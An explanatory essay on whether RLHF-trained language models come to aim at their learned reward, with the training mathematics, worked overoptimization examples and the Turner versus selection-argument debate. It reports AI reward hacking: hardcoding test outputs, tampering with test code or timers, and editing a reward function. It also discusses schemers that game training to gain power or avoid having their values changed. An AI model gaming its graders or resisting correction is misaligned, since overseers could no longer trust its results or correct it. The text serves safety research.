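# Does an RLHF policy adopt the learned reward as its goal? What reward-model overoptimization shows

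## The question, and the parts of RLHF it depends on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The score only approximates what people want, so if developers take this last step far enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

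An overoptimized model may have adopted the score as its goal. Alternatively, training may have shifted the model's existing tendencies by a limited amount, or left it with habits that happened to score well. The difference matters in practice because a model that aims at its score should behave differently from one with bad habits once the scoring changes or stops. Which explanation is right depends on details of how RLHF works.

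### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work built on. The OpenAI team began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team finetuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference model, a fixed point for measuring later drift.

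The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model: a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of a next word. The training ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a labeler prefers one response to the other:

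P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. If the scores are equal, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either response. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians), so a score of 5 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

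The comparisons are a noisy record of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer, and more cautious. A reward model trained on many such pairs may reward all three properties.

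In the last step, the language model is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response to each of another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each episode ends after one response. The score is not included in the policy's input and affects the policy only through changes to its weights.

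### The training objective

Leaving aside an extra term that Ouyang and colleagues used to preserve performance on other language tasks, the quantity that this training tries to maximize is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

In this expression, x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy generates. The policy is π, π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x, and π(·|x) is its whole distribution over responses to x. The reference model is π₀. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E is its average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The objective averages this over prompts too. Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting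 point, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a smaller one leaves more room to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to reduce overoptimization.

To compute the KL divergence, one takes the natural logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) for each response and averages it, weighting each response by how often the policy gives it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one and a long one, and the reference model gives each half the time. Training moves the policy to the long response 90% of the time. The divergence is then

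0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the reference model had given the long response only 1% of the time, the same final policy would lie about 3.8 nats away, some ten times as far. With β at 0.1, the move costs 0.04 points of reward in one case and 0.38 in the other. The penalty thus falls hardest on responses that the reference model would rarely have produced, a property that Lambert also stresses.

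Developers can limit drift without a penalty term. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, maximize the expected score while keeping the average divergence at or below some value K. Stopping training early has a similar effect. *KL budget* means the divergence that a policy is allowed, or has reached, under any of these methods.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and graders

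The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the standard the proxy should track, which for a chat assistant means something like people's real preferences among its answers. In Aouad and colleagues' formulation, nobody ever observes the gold reward, which makes the gap between the two hard to study. To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the fixed model, and could then measure both scores at every stage of optimization.

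Overoptimization is the range in which more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is flawed. His examples are wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Each is an *exploit*, a kind of response that scores above its real worth.

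A learned reward model is one kind of *grader*, meaning any process that scores a model's output. Much recent training instead uses coded graders, such as unit tests, which run a program and check the result. Lambert describes recipes that combine the two, such as the openly documented Tülu 3, which follows training on preference data with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can verify. Both kinds of grader have flaws, but a test suite follows explicit rules that a capable policy may be able to guess, or even read if it can access the file, while a learned reward model's flaws are encoded in its weights and not written down anywhere. Evidence that a model reasons about its unit tests therefore does not automatically apply to a policy trained on human preferences.

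### Three readings of a trained policy

On the *bounded correction* reading, RLHF makes limited changes to the probabilities of responses the reference model could already give, and adds no new goal. The objective suggests this reading because its exact solution is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, however high its score.

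The *reinforced habits* reading is that training strengthened behaviours that came before high scores, and the policy now produces them in situations like those where they scored well, without representing the reward at all. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for a view of this kind, in which reward shapes an agent's cognition without becoming what the agent values.

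On the *operative objective* reading, the policy chooses responses because it believes they will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes this idea measurable by defining reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model can consistently earn high reward without meeting this definition, since it may have no internal concept of reward. The definition does include a policy that doesn't value reward for its own sake but pleases its grader to avoid modification and so protect some other aim.

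These readings can overlap. A policy might stay within a small KL budget and also run on habits, since the budget limits only changes in output, not the mechanism that produces them. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as relative to the type of input. A model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments.

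The phrase "adopting the reward" causes much confusion because it can mean either that the policy values features the reward model scores highly, such as length or agreement with the user, or that it aims at the score itself. Suppose developers replaced the reward model with one that favours short answers, and the policy learned of the change. A policy that valued length would keep writing long answers, whereas one that aimed at the score would shorten them. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running to the right had gone along with reward in training, and the agent kept doing it even where the reward lay elsewhere. Valuing a feature, however strongly, belongs with reinforced habits, and the reward is an operative objective only if the policy aims at the score.

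The table gives what each reading predicts in its simplest form.

| Case | Bounded correction | Reinforced habits | Operative objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| More optimization against the same reward model | Probability shifts further towards high-scoring responses; gold reward may fall | Rewarded behaviours grow more frequent and more extreme; gold reward may fall | The policy gets better at finding whatever scores well; gold reward may fall |
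| Developers change the reward model and resume training | The policy drifts gradually towards a new weighting | Old behaviours persist until the new rewards wear them down | Behaviour switches once the policy learns what now scores well |
| The policy learns of a new flaw in the grader, with no further training | No more use of the flaw than the reference model would make | No use of the flaw, unless it resembles something already rewarded | The policy exploits the flaw |
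| The policy believes that no grader is present | No change | No change, if the situation otherwise looks familiar | Rewarded behaviour loses its support and may lapse |

The third case needs the comparison with the reference model because a model that has learned to follow instructions may act on any hint about what someone wants, including a hint about a grader. Such a response is evidence about reinforcement learning only if that training made it stronger. The last case is also less conclusive than it looks, because a policy that aims at the score may wrongly suspect that a grader is watching, and then its behaviour would not change.

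A fall in gold reward does not by itself favour any of these readings, because all of them allow it (first row of the table). While the proxy and people's preferences agree, a policy that serves people and a policy that serves the score give the same answers, so good behaviour can't distinguish them. Past the peak of the gold reward, the two policies would give different answers, and the trained policy follows the proxy, as a policy that aimed at the score would. But training pushed it towards the proxy the whole time, whatever formed inside the network as a result. If overoptimization favours one reading, the evidence has to come from details such as how far the policy moved to reach its exploits and whether it finds new ones when the grader changes.

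## Arguments about whether training on a reward produces a model that wants it

Since a fall in gold reward fits all three readings, researchers have also argued from the training process. Alex Turner holds that reward strengthens whatever a model was doing when it scored well, and the model need not have been thinking about reward. His opponents reply that aiming for a high score leads to high reward in every training environment, so training should favour models that do it. Both arguments build on the older point that a trained network's own objective, if it has one, can differ from the objective developers used to train it.

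### The training objective and the network's own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes being optimized for an objective from being an optimizer. People designed bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, is an optimizer in this sense. The trained network may or may not be one. If it is, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one that training uses to select weights, which in RLHF is the reward model's score minus the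 KL penalty.

The two can differ because training judges a network only by what it outputs:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy they produce and θ* for the weights that training selects. The formula idealizes the network as a perfect optimizer of its own objective. O_mesa affects the selection only through the policy, so training cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour during training. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. The delay is evidence that the lamp earns the reward, but neither agent loses any reward by ignoring it.

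Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to learn proxies first, and the base objective (the one used in training) later if at all, partly because pursuing a proxy takes less computation. A child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies can also be simpler to encode, and there are more of them. These arguments were informal, and their paper contains no experiments.

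Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, with enough varied training, a network may come to represent the base objective fully, in one of several ways. The network's own objective might shift to match it, which they call internalization. Or the network might learn about the base objective as a fact about its situation. Its goal could then "point to" that fact, or the network could satisfy the base objective to serve some other goal, for instance to keep training from changing that goal.

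An RLHF policy that internalized its reward would value the features that its particular reward model scored highly, which belongs in the same category as reinforced habits. The policy aims at the score itself only if its goal refers to the score or it pursues the score as a means to another aim.

An experiment with the coin-collecting agent from the previous section supported this point. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent to play a platform game called CoinRun, using proximal policy optimization, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used for language models. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles,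 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting coins would have made the agent look better than it was, because an agent that runs right picks up many by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent in a later test got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and that better survival skills may explain the small difference.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether their agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The training algorithm also uses a critic, which is trained to predict future reward and whose estimates guide the agent's updates. These estimates were highest just before the wall, and removing the coin did not discernibly change them, so even the critic was tracking something that merely accompanied the coin.

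The failure depended on how much the coin's position varied during training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level.

These experiments show that a reward can produce a skilled agent without becoming the agent's goal. They are a weaker guide to overoptimization, because the coin agent did badly on its training reward once the levels changed, whereas an overoptimized policy does very well on its training reward but badly by the gold standard. Langosco and colleagues class the second kind of failure separately, as a misspecified reward. They also say that their results do not show the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described.

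### Turner's argument from reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner went further and denied that a reward function expresses a goal at all. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimization. He called an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward that normally comes from eating pizza, without the pizza, over pizza that brought no reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

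Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led there, such as looking forward to the company, remembering that the shop is close, taking out a wallet and lifting the slice. Most of these are about friends, shops and food rather than reward. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would strengthen that thought too, and the person would become a little more of a reward optimizer. But reward doesn't create such thoughts automatically. Turner proposed replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that an agent must want it.

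In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this part, noting that it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. He revised the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

In a second example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Suppose the robot learns that the button changes how it thinks. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because it can foresee that doing so would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to put less trash away. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but he counted this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

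The argument also depends on timing, because reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early, while its goals were still forming. An agent knows nothing about reward at the start of training. By the time it finds out, it already cares about things that went along with reward, and those existing goals make reward less likely to become its main goal. Turner allowed that reward might still become a weaker, secondary value, as he thought it was for some people.

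Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. In value iteration, for example, the value of a rewarding state spreads back to every state that can lead to it, so an agent would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner answers that such guarantees require far more exploration than any real agent does, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. The same limit applies to RLHF. The policy learns only from responses it generates, so a very high-scoring answer that it never tries has no effect on its weights.

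In 2022, Turner identified a large gap in his analysis, which did not cover what happens when developers start with a pretrained language model, as they do in RLHF.

### The selection argument

The opposing argument concerns which policies training would keep, however they first arose. A habit scores well only in the situations it suits, while aiming at the score works wherever there is a score, including when the grader is wrong and an exploit scores higher than the intended task. If training keeps whatever scores best, it should tend to keep policies that aim at the score.

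The argument is most persuasive for very broad training. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra considers a single powerful network trained on human feedback to develop software, write novels, play games and do many other tasks. The tasks have little in common except that people grade them.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses *training-gaming* to mean optimizing for reward on the current episode, and points out that a model could do this without valuing reward. For example, it might want its designers to get raises and know that its high reward would help them. People more often worry about a model that seeks reward to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems, because training would change a low-scoring model or leave it with less influence. Carlsmith calls models with this motive schemers. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so many goals that extend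 beyond the current episode could lead a model to pursue its score.

Turner had answered the basic version of the selection argument in his 2022 essay. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that care about it, so selecting for something does not in general produce an agent that wants it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward.

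A more recent version of the selection argument accepts much of this. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025, and Mallen restated it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model asks which patterns of thought would, through the actions they cause in training, do most to keep themselves in the deployed system. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three main families of answer:

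- fitness-seekers, which want influence over the deployed system's behaviour, or something closely tied to it such as reward;
- schemers, which want that influence for the sake of something further;
- kludges, which are collections of narrower motives, such as flattering users and hardcoding test results, that together score as well as possible in training.

Mallen notes that the best-scoring versions of all three families behave identically in training, assuming that only one behaviour scores best. All of them would exploit a grader's errors wherever doing so raised their score. An overoptimized chat policy could therefore belong to any of the three. A kludge is much the same as a set of reinforced habits. Mallen also concedes that this model of motivation leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could turn out to be the main influence on them.

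Something besides selection has to break the tie, and the leading candidate is the diversity of training. Suppose developers spread 100,000 training episodes evenly over 1,000 environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced in at most 100 episodes, while reasoning about what the grader will reward could be reinforced in all 100,000. Turner had acknowledged in his 2022 essay that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward from many tasks at once, but he added that it would equally favour agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

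*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model, expresses the idea as a scaling law. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in diversity. A commenter on the post wrote that reward-seeking dominates if it transfers between environments better than the model can learn skills specific to each one. The commenter suspected that this happens when the reward depends only on results, and suggested rewarding responses for staying on task. None of these claims comes from measurements of a real language model.

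The diversity argument applies only partly to ordinary RLHF. The prompts vary widely, but a single reward model scores all of them, and habits such as writing at length or agreeing with the user can score well on most of them. These habits also transfer to new prompts. Training against many graders with conflicting criteria would more clearly favor a policy that works out what each one rewards. With one fixed reward model, the selection argument gives little reason to expect the policy to learn an operative objective rather than a set of general habits.

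### Turner's revision and the replies

By 2025, language models were exploiting flaws in their graders often enough that people asked Turner whether his essay had been wrong. He replied in December with *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, which argues that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function or by searching, as it answers, for the text its particular reward model would score highest. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing a test's expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner argued that nearly all the reward hacking observed by then was specification gaming.

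As support, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That result concerns tampering, and he agreed that reward optimization also includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximize reward. He said there were no experimental data on this, and he didn't think a model's written reasoning could settle it either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward for some further purpose, or valuing it for itself. By the same standard, an RLHF policy that has learned to pad its answers is gaming its specification, but the padding doesn't show whether it is also optimizing reward.

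Turner withdrew the argument from timing. A language model has read about reward and reward optimization before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be there from the start for training to strengthen. He gave two further reasons for thinking direct reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems chase reward, and may then behave that way themselves. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. This is a substantial retreat, because the timing argument had made reward-seeking look unlikely even in an agent capable of understanding reward. It does not undermine his broader claim that training on a reward does not by definition create a desire for it.

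Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he set out conditions under which he would be wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication would have to show a system that meets all of these criteria:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward signal without the task to the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
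- It acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward and without finetuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

His second prediction is about the cause. It fails only if the first one fails and researchers also rule out that the model is imitating what it has read. They could do this by replicating the result in a model trained without any text about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after a reliable method has removed stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

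The third criterion is stricter than Turner's 2022 definition, which required only the preference. It also makes the prediction hard to apply to RLHF, where the policy normally has no access to the reward model and can influence it only through the text of an answer. It is unclear whether an answer written to fool a reward model would count as "deceiving the process". A policy could choose every word to raise its score without refuting the prediction.

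*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a result that comes close to the first criterion. The researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning in MoneyWorld, a synthetic environment where a display such as an account balance shows the agent its payoff. The trained policies chased the displayed payoff in new domains, neglected the real task to do so, and followed the display wherever the researchers rewrote it. Policies that had never seen the display stayed honest. However, following a display is different from tampering with it, and the agent can see the display, much like the coin in CoinRun. The policies may have learned to value a visible number that went along with reward, and RLHF policies normally see no such number.

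Several commenters on Turner's 2025 post thought he had drawn his distinction in the wrong place. One argued that models like OpenAI's o3 optimize for reward in a weak sense, because they "want" to solve the task and sometimes do strange things to solve it that training never explicitly rewarded. The commenter added that these models' idea of solving the task is closer to reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with test code. The commenter did not expect o3 to seize control of its own reward signal and thought the motive probably applied only in certain kinds of coding work, but argued that if it grew stronger in later models, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization.

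METR, which evaluates frontier models, reports in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that o3 exploited its grader in 39 of 128 runs on one set of tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on another. This fits the idea that reward hacking depends on context. The gap could also reflect how many exploits each set offered, so it doesn't establish a motive.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters in practice, because the two kinds of optimizer differ only when a model can overwrite the reward value, and a deployed model has no reward value to overwrite. Others replied that future systems may keep learning after deployment, and that a true reward optimizer would call for different precautions, especially in securing the reward function. One participant raised the case of a model that overwrote a timer to return zero after developers asked it to speed up a function, and asked whether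 the timer is part of the reward function or something the reward function observes. A reply compared the timer to a camera and said the reward function observes it, but admitted that some cases are borderline.

Another disagreement was over whether literal reward-seeking is plausible. One commenter thought that many people would stimulate their own reward systems directly if they could reliably do so, and that people mostly avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. Someone else asked whether coding models stop short of maximizing reward because their graders only pass or fail them. That question matters for RLHF because a reward model gives a graded score, so a passing answer can still score higher. But a graded score also gives a habit of writing longer answers more room to grow, so graded scoring alone doesn't favour either explanation, reward-seeking or habit.

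### Evidence that each side would accept

Turner would be convinced by a model that gives up the task to get at the reward signal without having been trained or told to. More examples of hardcoded tests or padded answers would not change his mind. Commenters who spoke of weak reward optimization need only see a model find new exploits while working on a task, as long as training had not already rewarded those exploits.

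Mallen looks to behaviour outside training, where motives that produced the same actions in training begin to produce different ones. A capable reward-seeker should find creative new routes to reward when they are available. A kludge tuned to its training environments is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike any it has met before, or at least to do so competently. A more controlled test, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, is to change what a model believes about its grader. This would detect a policy that chooses its answers to get a high score but never tampers with anything, which Turner's third criterion would miss.

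The diversity argument predicts that models trained against a wider range of tasks and graders will depend more on their beliefs about what the grader will reward, even when their scores are no higher. If that dependence did not increase as training broadened, proponents of the selection argument would lose their best answer to Turner's point that training favours everything that accompanies reward.

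## What the mathematics of KL-limited training implies

The best formal support for the bounded correction reading is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and renormalizes them. This reweighting is enough to produce overoptimization, even though nothing in the formula corresponds to a goal.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

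J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find its maximum without calculus. The first step is to define a new distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

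J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 7.4 when β is 0.5. Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the reference model. Physicists call the same form the Boltzmann distribution, and it is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and describes work on language models as largely rediscovering it.

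### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possibility (the prior), multiplies it by how strongly the new evidence supports that possibility, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. The value of β determines how much the evidence counts.

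In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, e^r is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. One could sample from this policy without any training by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability e^r. The procedure works for any reward that has a maximum, because subtracting the maximum from every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes every e^(r/β) a valid probability.

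The language model in this procedure has learned nothing about reward, but the texts that pass the filter have exactly the distribution of a perfectly trained RLHF policy. This is the clearest example of the bounded correction reading. However, the filter uses the reward model to decide whether to keep each text. A deployed RLHF policy has no such filter, so its weights must reproduce the filter's effect, and the Bayesian account does not explain how they do it.

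Korbak and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly and the policy explores every possible text. Methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximizing a reward get comparable results. They concluded that RLHF works because it moves the model towards a target distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward.

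That claim is about why the method succeeds and doesn't show that the trained network lacks a goal. The equivalence holds in both directions, so the policy that matches the posterior also earns the most reward after the KL penalty. Bayesian updating also doesn't protect against bad evidence. If the reward model overrates a response, the formula counts the mistake as strong evidence for that response.

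### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 6 | −3 |

Before training, the expected gold reward is 0.1 · 2 − 0.001 · 3 = 0.197.

With β at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰, e² and e⁶, which are 1, 7.39 and 403. The products are 0.899, 0.739 and 0.403, and they add up to 2.041. Dividing each by this total gives 0.440 for the ordinary answer, 0.362 for the good one and 0.198 for the exploit. The expected gold reward is now 0.362 · 2 − 0.198 · 3 ≈ 0.13. The KL divergence is

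0.440 · ln(0.440 / 0.899) + 0.362 · ln(0.362 / 0.1) + 0.198 · ln(0.198 / 0.001) ≈ −0.31 + 0.47 + 1.04 = 1.20 nats.

The same calculation for other values of β gives the following results.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
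| 1.5 | 0.674 | 0.285 | 0.041 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.198 | 1.91 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.962 | 5.84 | −2.82 | 6.55 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks near β = 1.5 and then collapses. At first the good answer gains more probability than the exploit because it starts out 100 times as common. But the exploit's proxy reward is 4 points higher, so training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the good answer's by e^(4/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 1. It passes 100 at about β = 0.87, where the exploit becomes more common than the good answer.

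More generally, slightly weakening the penalty raises the expected gold reward as long as the proxy and gold rewards have a positive covariance under the current policy, that is, when answers with higher proxy scores also tend to be better. The covariance depends on the policy because the policy determines how likely each answer is. In the example, it is positive under the reference model, where the exploit is rare, and turns negative when β falls just below 1.5. The reward model doesn't change, and its errors matter more only because the policy more often produces the answers it scores wrongly.

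The rise and fall come entirely from multiplication and division, and a lookup table could implement every row. The shape of the curve, which later experiments measured in real policies, is therefore not evidence by itself that a policy represents a goal. The fall also depends on the exploit's gold reward. If it were 3 instead of −3, stronger optimization would only improve the answers.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies a more general version in which a proxy overrates a group of rare bad outputs. The bad outputs have a combined probability of ε under the reference model, and each scores γ points above the single good output. In the notation used here, they make up half of the optimal policy's outputs when β = γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε). Because of the logarithm, rarity gives little protection. If γ is 4, bad outputs with a combined probability of one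 in a thousand reach half at β = 0.58. If they are a thousand times rarer, they reach half at β = 0.29.

Rare errors are also hard to detect in advance. With γ at 4 and ε at one in a thousand, the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is only 0.025, since almost every output is the good one. In experiments on clinical note generation and a controlled sycophancy task, Dandapanthula and colleagues used a small number of ground-truth labels to correct an AI judge before optimizing against it. Reward hacking remained when the labels covered ordinary outputs from the base model, but decreased when they covered outputs that an optimized model might plausibly produce. This supports the view that optimization makes rare, overrated outputs common. It isn't evidence against the policy aiming at its score, because a policy with that aim would also drop an exploit that the judge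 no longer overrated.

The word "bounded" can also mislead here. At β = 0.5, the exploit is 962 times as likely as it was before training, and the policy gives it 96% of the time. To someone who saw only its answers, this policy would look entirely devoted to its score. The formula limits how much more likely training can make any response, but the limit is a factor of e^(range of scores/β), which is about 163,000 in this case.

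### Recovering the reward from the policy

The same formula suggests an argument for the opposite view. With the prompt put back in, the rearranged version from the derivation is

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Anyone who knows β and both models' probabilities can therefore recover the reward, apart from the term β ln Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the example at β = 2, the log-ratios multiplied by 2 are −0.35 for the ordinary answer, 1.65 for the good one and 5.65 for the exploit. Adding 0.35 to each gives the original scores of 0, 2 and 6. Someone who didn't know β would still recover the scores up to a common scale.

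A policy can encode the whole reward function however little training has changed its behavior. At β = 100, the optimal policy is 0.00002 nats from the reference model, and the probability of the exploit has risen from 0.001 to 0.00106. Telling the two models apart would take something like 100,000 sampled answers. But the exploit's log-ratio, multiplied by 100, still exceeds the ordinary answer's by exactly 6, which is the difference between their rewards.

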